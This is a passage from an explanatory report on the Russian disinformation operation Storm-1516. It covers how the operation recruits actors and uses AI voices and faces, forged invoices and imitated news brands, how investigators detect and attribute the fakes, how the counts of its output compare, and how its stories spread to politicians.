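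Smaller newsrooms have fewer options. In November 2025, six months after the Sandu story came out, the article with Dumitrescu's name was still online. He said his team lacked the resources for a long legal fight, though it would probably start one if the problem continued. Other outlets have acted faster. *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine* (Shandra, 2026) reports that Euromaidan Press got a copy of its website taken down in October 2026. The operators had used the copy to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on Kramatorsk.

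The damage depends partly on what a journalist usually covers. Brown thought a false story about Ukrainian politics did her little harm because she doesn't write about politics. An invented rumour about a pop star would have worried her more. For someone like Dumitrescu, the false story is about the subject on which readers need to trust him.

### How the operators find actors, and whether AI is replacing them

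Very little is known about recruitment. VIGINUM thinks that the operators find amateurs both in Russia and abroad, and that most of them read out a text they were sent. It hypothesises that performers outside Russia may be recruited through online services. The Ukrainian Week says, without giving a source, that most of the filming takes place in St Petersburg. The Cartier woman fits this claim, but the man in Courchevel does not.

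There is no reliable figure for what they earn. Hock's account of the files from Dougan's devices mentions payments for websites and none to performers. Other Russian propaganda gives a rough idea of how such work can be arranged:

- In 2022, an actor in a video encouraging Russians to sign up for the war received 8,000 roubles, or about $115. He said he had not known what kind of video it was until he was on set, according to Meduza's *I hope this propaganda won't influence viewers* (2022).
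- In 2024, journalists identified two actors in a video meant to discourage Ukrainians from joining the army. One of them had found an earlier propaganda job through a recruitment chat for actors, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Identities of actors in Russian video aimed at undermining mobilisation in Ukraine* (2024) reports.

Neither video has a known connection to Storm-1516. Both needed Russian speakers, who are easy to find in Russia, whereas a French speaker willing to travel to an Alpine resort may cost much more to hire. The Meduza case shows that performers may not know what they are taking part in, which could also be true of some of Storm-1516's amateurs.

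AI is cheaper than hiring an actor. Guillaume Kuster, founder of CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks influence operations, told Euronews that a voice-generation tool costs about $10 or $12 a month. The Russian actor's fee would have paid for roughly ten months. The Ukrainian Week argues that a convincing whistleblower no longer requires an actor or a director, and the videos that impersonated Matthew Metro and Zyon Lewis support this.

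AI can also disguise an actor. A video about another supposed shopping trip by Zelenska featured "Amina El Mansouri", presented as a French stylist of Moroccan origin. According to Ukrinform's *Russian fake*, an actress played the part and somebody replaced her face with one from stock photographs. Ukrinform does not attribute the video to Storm-1516, but Storm-1516's operators could disguise their own performers in the same way, so that a search for the face would lead to the wrong person.

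Reusing a synthetic face can expose the operators. In early 2026, an invented journalist, "Aziz Yerganian", wrote for Turkish outlets that Armenia planned new legal protections for Islam. Armenian fact-checkers thought his portrait was probably AI-generated. "Gevorg Khachatryan", a supposed Armenian priest, told the Foundation to Battle Injustice that the authorities had kidnapped and tortured him. gnidaproject compared the two men's faces using a face comparison tool and found them practically identical. The researchers could not tell whether the operators had based both faces on one real person or put the journalist's face on the priest.

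The operators do not always need a fake journalist. Gnidaproject lists ten false stories about Armenia from that winter. Nine also appeared under the name of Okay Deprem, a real pro-Russian writer of Turkish origin, and Yerganian was the author of the tenth.

They may also be using fewer witnesses of any kind. The same list covers more than 40 campaigns between late November 2025 and late March 2026, and mentions testimony from a supposed witness in only three. Most of the others are collages of pictures and clips, often with an article on a fake website. The descriptions are short, so gnidaproject may have left some witnesses out. The witness in one of the three, a story about typhus on a French aircraft carrier, was only an AI-generated voice that sounded almost the same as the narrator's.

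## How are stock footage, real news clips and forged documents combined?

In a typical Storm-1516 video, a narrator makes an accusation over a series of images, which may include stock footage, genuine clips of the accused person and a forged document. The operators often add a news outlet's logo or layout.

Stock footage of a yacht or a bank gives viewers something to look at while the narrator talks, but proves nothing. Genuine clips show the accused person at a real place or event. The forged document supplies the price and date that a rumour lacks, and people can share a screenshot of it separately. A news outlet's logo suggests that a newsroom has already checked the story. *Hijacking news*, a March 2025 AFP report by Chopra, Lehn and Angueloff, cites NewsGuard as saying that such fakes exploit the credibility of trusted news organisations. One example was a video styled as a *Wall Street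 Journal* report.

Stock footage, real news clips and forged documents are more convincing together than separately. A clip of a politician visiting Paris is not evidence of a purchase, and anyone could have typed an invoice. Shown one after the other, the clip and the invoice seem to prove that the politician was there and bought something.

Many of the stories also include a true detail. In December 2025, the operators spread a collage claiming that Armenia would remove Mount Ararat from its banknotes and coat of arms. Armenia had in fact removed the mountain from its border stamps, and gnidaproject thinks the operators wanted to exploit discontent over that change. Anyone who looked up the claim could find real reports about the stamps. The true detail also makes the story harder to deny, because the government has to confirm the change to the stamps before it can deny the others.

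### The stolen Cézanne, part by part

The fake BBC report about a stolen Cézanne in Zelensky's office lasts about 90 seconds. Several fact-checkers, including the Ukrainian site StopFake, traced its parts to their sources.

| Part of the video | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of three paintings near Parma | Real | The BBC reported the theft |
| Zelensky speaking in his office | Real footage with a false date | StopFake found the original on his YouTube channel, dated 19 January |
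| The Cézanne on the wall | Edited in | The original shows a landscape by Andriy Chebotaru |
| Shots of the presidential website | Altered | Schumann |
| Narrator's voice | AI-generated | Schumann |
| Comments by an art recovery expert | Real, from a BBC interview about the theft | The expert confirmed them to Malashenko |
| BBC News logo and banner | Forged presentation | The BBC said the report was fake |

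The dates alone disprove the story. The footage of Zelensky was online by 19 January, and the robbers broke into the museum on the night of 22 March, so the Cézanne was still in Italy when he spoke. The operators avoided this problem by dating the address to 16 April, but Malashenko found no address from that day on the president's website. The five days between the supposed address and the first known post on X don't show how quickly the operators worked, because they could have taken the footage at any time from January onward.

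The narrator claims that the president's office published the video on its website and then removed it. This explains to viewers why they can't find the video there and makes its absence look like a cover-up. The sequel to the first Storm-1516 story similarly explained the reporter's silence by saying he had been murdered.

The expert, Chris Marinello, founded a company that recovers stolen art. In the real interview, he said that thieves move works through "Belgium or Eastern Europe", where buyers often check less carefully. The narrator introduces this as a comment about countries with weak rule of law. Marinello was not talking about Zelensky, but viewers who have just seen the painting in an office in Kyiv can easily connect his remark to Zelensky. Marinello told Malashenko that the claim was absurd. According to Full Fact, the video ends with the interview, which is genuine BBC material.

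Schumann describes the original footage as an Associated Press interview, whereas the other three fact-checks trace it to a video that Zelensky's office published. Both accounts date it to January. Schumann also doesn't explain how she established that AI had generated the voice. Even if AI produced both the voice and the painting, the story depends at least as much on the false date and on real material arranged in a misleading order.

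Other fakes are made the same way. In July 2026, a fake BBC report claimed that Olena Zelenska had worn a pendant stolen from the Lalique Museum in France. Malashenko (2026) reports in *FAKE BBC Report Claims Olena Zelenska Was Spotted Wearing Stolen Lalique Pendant* that the BBC denied publishing the report and that somebody had digitally added the pendant to her neck. According to StopFake, the material came partly from the presidential couple's visit to Paris on 13 July.

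DW examined an earlier video, supposedly from Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, which claimed that jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 had turned up in the home of Timur Mindich, a billionaire and former associate of Zelensky. The theft was real, as was the corruption scandal in Kyiv that had recently implicated Mindich. The similarities don't prove that the same people made all three fakes, since anyone can copy a successful format.

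### Invoices and altered articles

The operators forge invoices, public registers, government papers, film posters, newspaper articles and social media screenshots. VIGINUM found that they use these mainly as evidence of compromising purchases and transfers. Such forgeries fit the story of stolen Western aid, which VIGINUM counted in 14 of the 77 operations it studied.

It also suggests that the operators may work from photographs of real documents they find online. A genuine invoice would give them a believable layout, so they would only need to replace the names and amounts.

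In July 2024, Storm-1516 circulated an invoice that supposedly showed Zelenska buying a Bugatti for €4.5 million while her husband was on an official visit to France. The visit made it seem possible that she had bought the car there, and the invoice served as purported proof. VIGINUM found enough inconsistencies and inaccuracies in the document to confirm it was forged.

A poor forgery can still fool viewers of a video, because it may be on screen for only a few seconds and few people know what a Bugatti invoice should look like. However, a detailed document gives investigators more to check, since an invoice has to include a price and a date that a witness could leave vague.

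The operators made a more basic mistake with an article supposedly from *The Independent*, the British news outlet. The article was dated after the video that showed it had first appeared. VIGINUM suggests they may have altered a real article's HTML, the code that determines what a browser displays. A person can change this code in their own browser without affecting the outlet's website, so a screenshot can show the real logo, typeface and menus around an invented headline.

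The wrong date may have been a careless mistake, or the operators may have entered the planned release date and then posted the video early. Readers could catch the error without special software by comparing the two dates or searching for the headline on the outlet's own site.

The operators have also made their stories appear to come from Ukrainian sources. In May 2024, they made it look as if a Ukrainian Telegram channel had been the first to post a video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. That October, they used another Ukrainian channel for the claim that Zelensky had bought Hitler's car. This makes the stories look less like Russian propaganda, and viewers may take them as embarrassing admissions.

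Before the 2024 French parliamentary elections, Storm-1516 put a genuine email address on a fake website. The site imitated that of Emmanuel Macron's coalition, Ensemble, and offered voters €100 for their support. To claim the money, voters were told to send their social security number to the address, which belonged to Macron's party.

### The fake Euronews report about Péter Magyar

Shortly before Hungary's election in April 2026, the operators used a collage with a generated voice and the branding of Euronews, a European broadcaster, to claim that the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, had insulted Donald Trump at a rally and promised to withdraw from recent deals with the United States. gnidaproject dates the campaign to around 23 March. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) describes what is probably the same clip, in which Magyar supposedly called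 Trump a "senile grandpa".

The campaign also linked to an article on a copy of the Euronews website with a similar address. Viewers who doubted the video and followed the link would have reached a page that appeared to confirm it. Maldita.es reported that the campaign also used a real journalist's name, which made the story look more authentic. But the video, the copied site and the use of the name all came from the operators, so a reader had to visit the real Euronews site to find independent evidence.

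For some stories about Hungary, the operators used newly created websites with unfamiliar names instead of imitating established outlets. On 19 March they used such sites to spread a video accusing a politician from Magyar's party of helping Ukraine recruit Hungarians to fight. Nine days later they used them to link the party's vice-president to Jeffrey Epstein's trafficking network. An invented outlet lacks the instant credibility of an imitated one, but it has no real editor who can deny the story within hours.

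### NewsGuard's count of imitated news brands

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, published in September 2026, counted 906 Russian fakes that used the names of real news outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. According to Novaknown, the fakes imitated 163 outlets in 21 countries. Euronews was the most common target (82), followed by the French outlets *Libération* (39), BFM (35) and France 24 (34), and then the BBC (30).

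Boursorama's *Euronews, Libération, AFP* (2026) reports that eight of the 15 most imitated outlets were French. The French presidential election in April 2027 probably explains some of the recent interest. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) reported in August that at least three campaigns against possible candidates had come to light within two weeks, and that some of these campaigns used the names of popular French outlets.

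NewsGuard found 44 fakes in the first half of 2025 and 421 in the first half of 2026. It originally put this increase of more than 850 percent in the study's headline. It later dropped that headline and added a note that the figure might overstate the rise, because its 2025 searches had been less rigorous.

If NewsGuard had missed half of the fakes in early 2025, for example, the real number would have been 88 and the increase less than fivefold. Imitation very likely did become more common, since a better search alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the exact rate is unknown.

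Novaknown argues that the total of 906 doesn't depend on the trend. That is true of the fakes NewsGuard found, but weaker searches in earlier years would also make the total too low. Nearly half of the 906 come from the first six months of 2026, which may again be partly due to the more thorough search. NewsGuard has a stake in the subject because 25 of the fakes used its name, although removing them would hardly change the result.

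### Storm-1516, Matryoshka and Doppelgänger

The 906 fakes come from three Russian operations, so the total is of little use for measuring Storm-1516 alone. Matryoshka is the most prolific of the three. Recorded Future (2024), which calls it Operation Overload, says it mixes imitation news reports, fake fact-checks and invented expert testimonials. According to Novaknown, Matryoshka posts around a dozen low-quality videos a day on X and Telegram. In July 2026, Ukraine's CCD attributed to it a fake edition of a Euronews programme in which an AI-generated voice claimed that $11 million had gone to Zelensky's parents.

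These simpler fakes can work without a narrator. AAP FactCheck's *Russian fake news content targeting Ukraine president's wife spreads online* examines a video in the BBC's format that consists of footage of Zelenska with captions claiming that she is under armed guard after trying to flee the country.

Doppelgänger's operators register web addresses close to those of the news sites they copy, for instance with a misspelling or an extra word, according to DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026*. Novaknown reports that the operation's output has fallen sharply since 2024, although DomainTools still describes a large set of imitation sites in 2026.

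Storm-1516 adopted the tactic later and produces fewer, more elaborate fakes. NewsGuard had linked nine stolen brands to it by the end of 2025. The later study's total of 163 covers all three operations and a longer period.

A rough comparison suggests that Storm-1516 made a minority of the 906 fakes. Bloomberg identified more than 190 of its stories up to April 2026. Even if each had appeared once as a fake report under a real outlet's name, they would make up about a fifth of NewsGuard's total, and many used no real outlet's name. The comparison is rough because Bloomberg's number is a minimum, its count stops five months before NewsGuard's, and one story can appear under several outlets' names.

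NewsGuard's total must also leave out much of Matryoshka's work, unless most of its videos carry no news brand. At a dozen videos a day, Matryoshka would produce more than 2,000 in six months, but NewsGuard counted only 421 fakes from all three operations in the first half of 2026. A complete count would probably make Storm-1516's share even smaller.

It can be difficult to attribute an individual fake to one operation. Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's investigation names Storm-1516 as the source of the Cézanne video, while Schumann links it to Matryoshka. According to bb.lv, France 24 thought only that a related network might be involved. The video carefully combines altered footage with a genuine interview, which is more like Storm-1516's work than a dozen crude videos a day. But neither summary gives technical evidence for its attribution, so Storm-1516 is the more likely source, but this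 isn't certain.

Researchers also disagreed about who made a video collage from February 2026, which carried the logo of the Armenian news outlet CivilNet and claimed that Armenia was preparing to ban abortion. CivilNet blamed Matryoshka, but gnidaproject attributes the campaign to Storm-1516. The video linked to articles by Okay Deprem, the pro-Russian writer whose name appears on many of Storm-1516's stories about Armenia. These links are better evidence of who made the video than the stolen logo, which either operation could have used.

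## How do investigators know what is AI-made, and how much of the output is it?

Investigators make three separate judgements about a suspected Storm-1516 item: whether the story is false, whether AI produced any of the pictures or sound, and whether Storm-1516 was behind it. Each needs its own evidence, though a phrase like "Russian deepfake" combines all three. The story about Zelensky's hotel in Courchevel was false, and VIGINUM attributes it to Storm-1516, but the man shown standing in the snow was real. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes AI-generated videos that Russian sources use to claim control of Ukrainian territory Russia has not seized. Those videos are false and AI-generated, but that alone does not show that Storm-1516 was behind them.

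### Is the story false?

Fact-checkers usually start with the people and companies named in the story, and with records that would exist if it were true. *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* reports that Bugatti denied the sale to Olena Zelenska, and Meduza notes that brokers involved in selling the two yachts denied that story. These denials carry more weight than one from Zelensky's office, because a seller has less reason to lie than a person accused of corruption. A record that makes the story impossible is stronger evidence. Zelenska was in Canada on the day she supposedly spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York, so disproving that story doesn't depend on a denial from her or Cartier.

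Accusations of sexual assault are harder to check because they concern private events that leave few records. A fact-checker who shows that the witness is an impostor removes the only evidence for the claim but doesn't prove that nothing happened. The Talarico case was unusually clear because the real Zyon Lewis could both expose the impostor and reject the accusation.

Fact-checkers can look for older copies of a picture with reverse image search, which converts the image into numbers describing its shapes and colours and finds similar sets of numbers in its index. For a video, they search for individual frames. An older copy with a different caption or background can expose a fake whether or not anyone used AI, as one did with the Cézanne on Zelensky's wall. Finding no older copy is only weak evidence of a deepfake, because the same result is expected for a newly generated face and for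 a private photograph that nobody has put online.

### Did AI make the pictures or sound?

Faults such as bad lip-sync or a frozen background are a reason to look more closely, but ordinary processing can cause some of them too. Social media platforms compress videos, discarding fine detail to make the files smaller, which can blur a speaker's teeth and make a nearly still background look completely still. A clip that somebody records from a screen and reposts, like the Cartier video, is compressed more than once.

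Compression also makes synthetic clips harder for automated detectors to identify. These detectors are AI systems that have learned to tell real clips from synthetic ones, partly by patterns too fine for people to see. Compression can erase these patterns or cover them with its own.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated in 2024. The material came from social media and from users of a detection service, and included 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio. Freely available detectors had done well on older research collections, but on this material their scores on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake fell by 50 percent for video and 48 percent for audio. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

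The test measured how well detectors worked on social media material as a whole, which is what a fact-checker needs to know. It did not isolate the effect of compression, since the clips also came from newer software and covered 52 languages. Detectors and video generators have changed since 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to the Hive tool that Lead Stories used on the midterm videos.

General-purpose chatbots are a poor way to check whether a video is AI-made. NewsGuard asked three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, about videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78 to 95 percent of the prompts.

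A detector's score is also easy to misread. Hive's tool rated one of the Talarico videos 99.1 percent likely to be AI-generated, but the real chance that a flagged clip is fake depends partly on what people submit. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real clips:

- If 500 of 1,000 clips are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 50 real clips, so 90 percent of its warnings are correct.
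- If only 50 of 1,000 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and 95 real clips, so only 32 percent are correct.

Fact-checkers mostly submit clips that already look suspicious, so they are closer to the first case. A platform that scanned every upload would be closer to the second. In either case, the score is little help in assessing a video with a human actor, because a perfect detector would correctly pass it as real.

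When VIGINUM calls the Matthew Metro video a "probable deepfake", it therefore means that AI generation best explains the available evidence, not that it has measured a probability. The testimony would still be fake if an actor had played Metro, although the label would be wrong. A finding may also cover only part of a video. For example, American intelligence agencies commented only on the voice in the video about a supposed CIA troll farm.

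### Did Storm-1516 make it?

The best public evidence for attribution is a technical link to someone already known to work for the operation. Infosindependants.fr, which first published the story about a Paris bridge and the Red Army, shared an IP address with at least 11 other sites tied to Dougan. One of them, falconeye.tech, promoted his professional services. It is hard to explain why an unconnected French news site would be on the same server.

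Links like this have become rarer. Since January 2024, the operators have increasingly used Cloudflare, a service that hides a site's real server, and hosting companies that put many unrelated customers on one machine. As a result, a shared address may now be very weak evidence, though it would have been strong evidence in 2023.

DFRLab sorts the technical evidence on websites into three levels. Shared tracking codes, email addresses and author accounts are strong signals, because an operator has to set them up deliberately. Shared internet addresses, page designs and images are supporting signals. A common hosting company or popular plug-in provides only context and can never link two sites by itself.

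The method worked well on 18 Armenian-language sites that the Finnish company CheckFirst had attributed to Storm-1516. The sites used 16 different designs, so a visitor was unlikely to connect them. But their image files all had random-looking names made from the same unusual set of letters and digits, a pattern DFRLab did not find on 43 other Armenian news sites. On 13 May 2026, the same image appeared on 15 of the sites within 45 minutes under a new type of name, and none of the 18 used the old pattern again. A single tool probably published to all 18 sites.

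The technical links show that the 18 sites belong together, but not who owns them, as DFRLab itself says. It started from sites that others had already attributed to Storm-1516, so the links tie the whole group to Storm-1516 only if at least one of those attributions is right.

DFRLab also tested a group of Turkish news outlets that had published many of the false stories about Armenia. It found no meaningful technical connection between them. Some shared Cloudflare addresses, but so do many unrelated sites. The negative result is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't find a connection in every group of sites tested.

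### Following the accounts

Researchers also look at who posts a story first. This method is limited because VIGINUM found that 45 of the 77 operations began on throwaway accounts, most of them created for a single story. At least 18 began on Dougan's sites or related accounts, and at least seven on the accounts of pro-Russian media outlets and influencers. When a story starts on a throwaway account, researchers rely more on who shares it next. According to Meduza, one X account, Johnny Midnight, has published almost 60 of Storm-1516's fakes.

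DFRLab tested whether such accounts write their own posts. It gave each word and pair of neighbouring words in a post a weight:

weight = frequency in the post × log(total posts ÷ posts containing the term)

DFRLab gave rarer words more weight and words that appeared in every post a weight of zero. It then compared the weights for each pair of posts about the same story. A score of 1 means that the two posts match, and 0 means that they share no terms. DFRLab treated scores above 0.75 as highly similar. Six accounts each posted near-identical messages in eight to 12 campaigns.

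Such scores are imperfect evidence of coordination because any two people writing about the same event will use some of the same names and terms. DFRLab also machine-translated 56 of the 529 messages into English, which tends to make different wordings more alike. A single high score could be a coincidence, but the same accounts repeating each other across eight or more stories is hard to explain without coordination.

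Sometimes a participant says where the material came from. Daniel Gugger, who spreads many of the stories in German, told the broadcaster NDR that he received them from Raphael Machado, a Brazilian activist allied with Alexander Dugin, and that he was not paid. Gnida Project had traced other material on Gugger's Telegram channel to Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist in Australia, so Gugger may have had several suppliers. The files from Dougan's devices could also help with attribution, since internal records require less guesswork than patterns seen from outside.

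### The risk of blaming the wrong operation

The accounts that spread Storm-1516's stories also promote other material, so not every post they make can be attributed to Storm-1516. In early 2026 they promoted a graphic by Rybar, a pro-war Russian media project, about launching Russian drones from Cuba. OpenAI separately traced AI-generated material from a Rybar-linked network, and the Gnida Project followed some of it to accounts including Johnny Midnight. The researchers did not count this as a Storm-1516 campaign because it didn't fit the usual pattern.

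Some operations also involve more than one group. The 77 operations VIGINUM counted include two that it says Storm-1516 carried out in support of Lakhta, Prigozhin's old influence project. One used an invented Algerian recruit to draw attention to a fake website for the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian military unit, and the other promoted a fake Ukrainian site for transgender people. In both cases, Lakhta had set up the website first. VIGINUM concludes that the two teams must have coordinated, so the operations can arguably be attributed to both.

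Storm-1516's fame adds to the risk of misattribution, because a false story about Zelensky buying a mansion will remind researchers of Storm-1516 no matter who made it. The Gnida Project therefore labels some campaigns only as "likely" Storm-1516 work. Attribution is most convincing when the site, the accounts and the style all suggest the same source.

### How much of the output is AI-made?

VIGINUM's estimate that more than half of the 77 operations used recruited people is compatible with Bloomberg's report that the operators process sound and video with AI. A single video could have both a real actor and a synthetic narrator, and Bloomberg's article itself described actors posing as whistleblowers, according to The Ukrainian Week. Bloomberg did not say how often the operators use AI, at least in Meduza's summary.

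The periods differ as well. VIGINUM's list covers August 2023 to 5 March 2025, and 23 of the 77 operations took place before February 2024, when VIGINUM says the use of synthetic voices and images began. Those early operations raise the share of operations with human performers.

However, the early operations cannot account for all the use of real people. More than half of the 77 operations, or at least 39, used them. Even if all 23 early operations did, so did at least 16 of the remaining 54, or about 30 percent. The true figure is probably higher. NewsGuard's account of a move from real people to AI personas in early 2024 is therefore right about the new technique, but AI personas did not completely replace real people.

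There seems to be no later comparable estimate. In its log for late November 2025 to late March 2026, the Gnida Project lists 44 campaigns and explicitly mentions a generated voice in only two, the fake Euronews report about Péter Magyar and the story about typhus on a French aircraft carrier. The project does not systematically record how the operators made the videos, so the other 42 campaigns did not necessarily use human narrators.

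The AI-made share also depends on what one counts. Nearly all the articles on Dougan's fake newspapers appear to be AI rewrites, and they far outnumber the videos, so most of the output by number of items is AI-made. Most of the 2026 videos plausibly contain some synthetic sound or altered footage, but nobody has published figures to confirm this. Videos that depend on a wholly synthetic person are probably a minority, since the operators mostly made collages that winter. A person may have invented the story even when AI did everything else.

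### Comparing the counts

The main counts of Storm-1516's output range from 34 to more than 190, largely because researchers counted different things over different periods.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM | Operations on any subject | August 2023 to 5 March 2025 | 77 |
| Bloomberg | Fabricated stories on any subject | August 2023 to April 2026 | Over 190 |
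| NewsGuard | False claims about the war in Ukraine | August 2023 to December 2025 | 44 |
| NewsGuard | False claims aimed at France and Germany | January 2025 to February 2026 | 34 |
| Gnida Project | Campaigns on any subject | Late November 2025 to late March 2026 | 44 |
| DFRLab | Campaigns against Armenia | June 2025 to June 2026 | 45 |

"Operation", "story" and "campaign" here all mean roughly the same thing, an invented claim together with the posts and articles that spread it. VIGINUM's and Bloomberg's counts are therefore fairly consistent, with VIGINUM's averaging about four a month and Bloomberg's about six. If both had used the same criteria, the operators would have produced about 113 stories in the nearly 14 months after VIGINUM stopped counting, or about eight a month.

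The Gnida Project's log allows a rough check on Bloomberg's finding that output doubled. VIGINUM lists 12 operations between 1 January and 5 March 2025, and the log has 20 campaigns for the same dates in 2026, an increase of two-thirds. Another 12 followed in the rest of March, when the Hungarian campaign was at its height, so a doubling over the quarter is believable.

The figures depend somewhat on whether campaigns involving the Foundation to Battle Injustice are counted as Storm-1516's. The Gnida Project attributes eight of the 44 campaigns it lists to Storm-1516 and the foundation jointly. Four of these fall between 1 January and 5 March 2026, and without them the increase shrinks to a third. According to Euromaidan Press, NewsGuard treats the foundation as a separate source and attributes six false claims to it.

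NewsGuard's numbers are lower mainly because it counts provably false claims that it has debunked, and its total of 44 covers only the war. NewsGuard (2026) separately counted 34 claims aimed at France and Germany, 30 from 2025 and four from 2026. It recorded 24 claims about the war for the operation in 2025, so several of that year's French and German claims must fall outside the war count. Others may appear in both counts, so the two totals can't be added together.

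NewsGuard's war count also exaggerates the operation's early growth. NewsGuard recorded six false claims in the first six months and 24 in a recent ten-month period. But VIGINUM lists 25 operations in those first six months, most of them about Ukraine, and 28 in the last six months of its study. Output was therefore fairly steady until early 2025, and part of NewsGuard's increase is probably due to closer attention to an operation that few people had heard of in 2023.

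In the best-known comparison, Maitland and Lee found that Storm-1516 spread 24 false claims about the war in 2025, against 15 from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. This is good evidence that the covert operation was a larger source of false claims than the official broadcasters. It doesn't show that Storm-1516 published more propaganda, because RT can publish a lot of misleading selective reporting and hostile commentary without adding any claims to NewsGuard's database.

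The two sides of the comparison also overlap. VIGINUM found that RT and Sputnik had repeated some of Storm-1516's stories, so a claim that the operators invented and RT broadcast could reasonably count for either side. With only nine claims between them, classifying a few such claims differently would change the size of the gap, though probably not its direction.

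## How far do the fakes travel, and do they change minds?

Some of Storm-1516's stories have drawn millions of views on X, and American politicians have repeated a few of them. Others attracted hardly any attention. Researchers know much more about how often the stories appeared on people's screens than about who believed them, and no study seems to have isolated an effect on votes.

### From the first post to a politician

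VIGINUM describes a chain of four steps: planting, laundering, amplification and pick-up. A story can skip a step, and the same people sometimes take part in more than one.

The operators usually plant a story through a throwaway account. All of the first 17 operations began this way, and the operators have used such accounts on six platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and X. They sometimes post the same video on two platforms, which keeps a copy online if one removes it and lets them complain of censorship. In February 2024, they posted a video on TikTok claiming that Pfizer vaccine trials had killed 40 children in Kyiv. It appeared on YouTube a day later with the explanation that platforms kept deleting it because of their "content policies".

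Since March 2024, the operators have increasingly had other people with established followings post the stories first, very probably for money. The owner of AlphaFox78, a pro-Trump account on X, admitted receiving $100 from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist in Australia, for posting a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the American election. Boikov had reportedly paid for about ten posts in all, beginning with harmless memes and later moving to political material.

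In the laundering step, the operators turn the video into an article and place it with a foreign news outlet. VIGINUM confirmed this step in at least half of the 77 operations it studied, mostly with outlets in Africa and the Middle East. For example, the video about Annalena Baerbock and a gigolo appeared on YouTube on 29 July 2024, and a Nigerian site published an article the next day. From 31 July, other accounts could cite a Nigerian source for something that had supposedly happened in Nigeria.

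Laundering is cheap. The website The South African acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish a claim that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. At least seven of the laundered articles carried a label such as "sponsored" or appeared in a section for paid content, but a reader who sees only a screenshot or a link on X may not realize the article was paid for.

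DFRLab found that established Turkish media were the first to report more than half of the Armenia stories it examined. Accounts on X then cited "Turkish media reports", as if several newsrooms had confirmed the claims independently. DFRLab did not establish that the outlets knowingly took part. The stories tended to suit each outlet's politics, so editors may have run them for that reason alone.

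To reach their intended audience, the operators publish stories on many websites and post in existing online discussions. More than a hundred of Dougan's websites carried the accusation against Tim Walz. NewsGuard identified at least 194 fake users who promoted the stories in the comment sections of outlets such as Fox News and the *Daily Mail*. To spread a false story about NATO soldiers assaulting a woman, someone posing as the victim posted in a Reddit forum with more than three million members and answered questions for several days.

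Some of the amplifiers appear to be ordinary marketing businesses. Before the Hungarian election, researchers at Clemson University found a group of accounts, many linked to Nigeria or other parts of Africa, that had moved from advertising to political messages. DFRLab reports that at least seven of these accounts also spread stories about Armenia, and it thinks some accounts in the Armenian campaigns were probably paid. It also mentions a screenshot of someone offering a French user €100 to post a video about Nikol Pashinyan, but nobody has confirmed that the offer was real.

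Finally, people and outlets outside the operation, such as Russian diplomats, state media and Western commentators, pick up the story because they believe it or find it useful. VIGINUM thinks most of them act on their own initiative, but it cannot rule out that the operators contact some of them.

Paid amplification is often hard to tell from unpaid pick-up, because a paid account and a sincere believer may post exactly the same words. A thousand unpaid reposts are better evidence of influence than ten thousand paid ones, because they show that a thousand people found the story worth repeating, not just that the operators have a budget.

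### The yacht story

The story about Zelensky's yachts is the best-known example of a fake that others picked up. In November 2023, "Shahzad Nasir", an invented Dubai journalist, claimed that associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million with money stolen from Western military aid. DC Weekly published the story, which made it look like a report from an American newspaper. The brokers and the BBC pointed out that neither yacht had been sold.

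The story nevertheless reached Congress. Meduza reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House of Representatives, shared it, and that JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, publicly repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed further support for Ukraine.

A senator had used the operators' fabrication to argue against supporting Ukraine, which is about as much as they could have hoped for. People who would ignore an unknown journalist on YouTube may well listen to a senator they voted for, and his supporters had no obvious reason to suspect a Russian source.

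However, the story about the yachts probably did not change Vance's mind. He and Greene had both opposed aid to Ukraine since 2022, so it gave them another argument for a position they already held. Congress approved another $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, after months of delay. Opponents of the aid had other objections, including a dispute over border security, and it is impossible to say whether the story changed any votes.

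Since then, according to YAC News, Vance, Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. have each repeated fabrications that researchers trace to Storm-1516 or another Russian network. The outlet adds that nobody has published evidence of the operators communicating with Trump's campaign or with Republican organisations. The operators may not need such contact if they invent stories that some politicians would like to be true and will repeat when they notice them.

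### Johnny Midnight

Johnny Midnight, an account on X, has spread the most Storm-1516 stories by Bloomberg's count. It had more than 630,000 followers when Bloomberg published its findings and had posted almost 60 of the fakes. If these were all different stories, the account had shared nearly a third of the 190 or so that Bloomberg identified. Nobody has publicly established who owns it, so it is unclear whether the owner is paid, works for the operation or just agrees with the stories.

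Since February 2024 the account has had a blue checkmark, which Meduza notes makes its posts more visible, though it is hard to say how much this helped. DFRLab compared the share of verified accounts with the number of views across 15 Armenian campaigns. In a campaign about banning recognition of the Armenian genocide, 59 percent of the accounts were verified and the posts received 12.87 million views. In another, about accepting 250,000 refugees, only 30 percent were verified, but the posts received 15.86 million views. So a campaign can do very well with a smaller share of verified accounts, but the comparison doesn't show what a checkmark does for an individual account, because the stories and the people posting them also differed.

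Other accounts matter more for their persistence than their fame. One called DangerousThinking took part in 26 of the 45 Armenian campaigns. It had published more than 373,000 posts since May 2023, over 325 a day on average. Almost 94 percent of its 2026 posts were reposts of other people's material. DFRLab suspects it is automated. An account like this can make a story look popular even if it has few attentive readers.

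### What the view counts show

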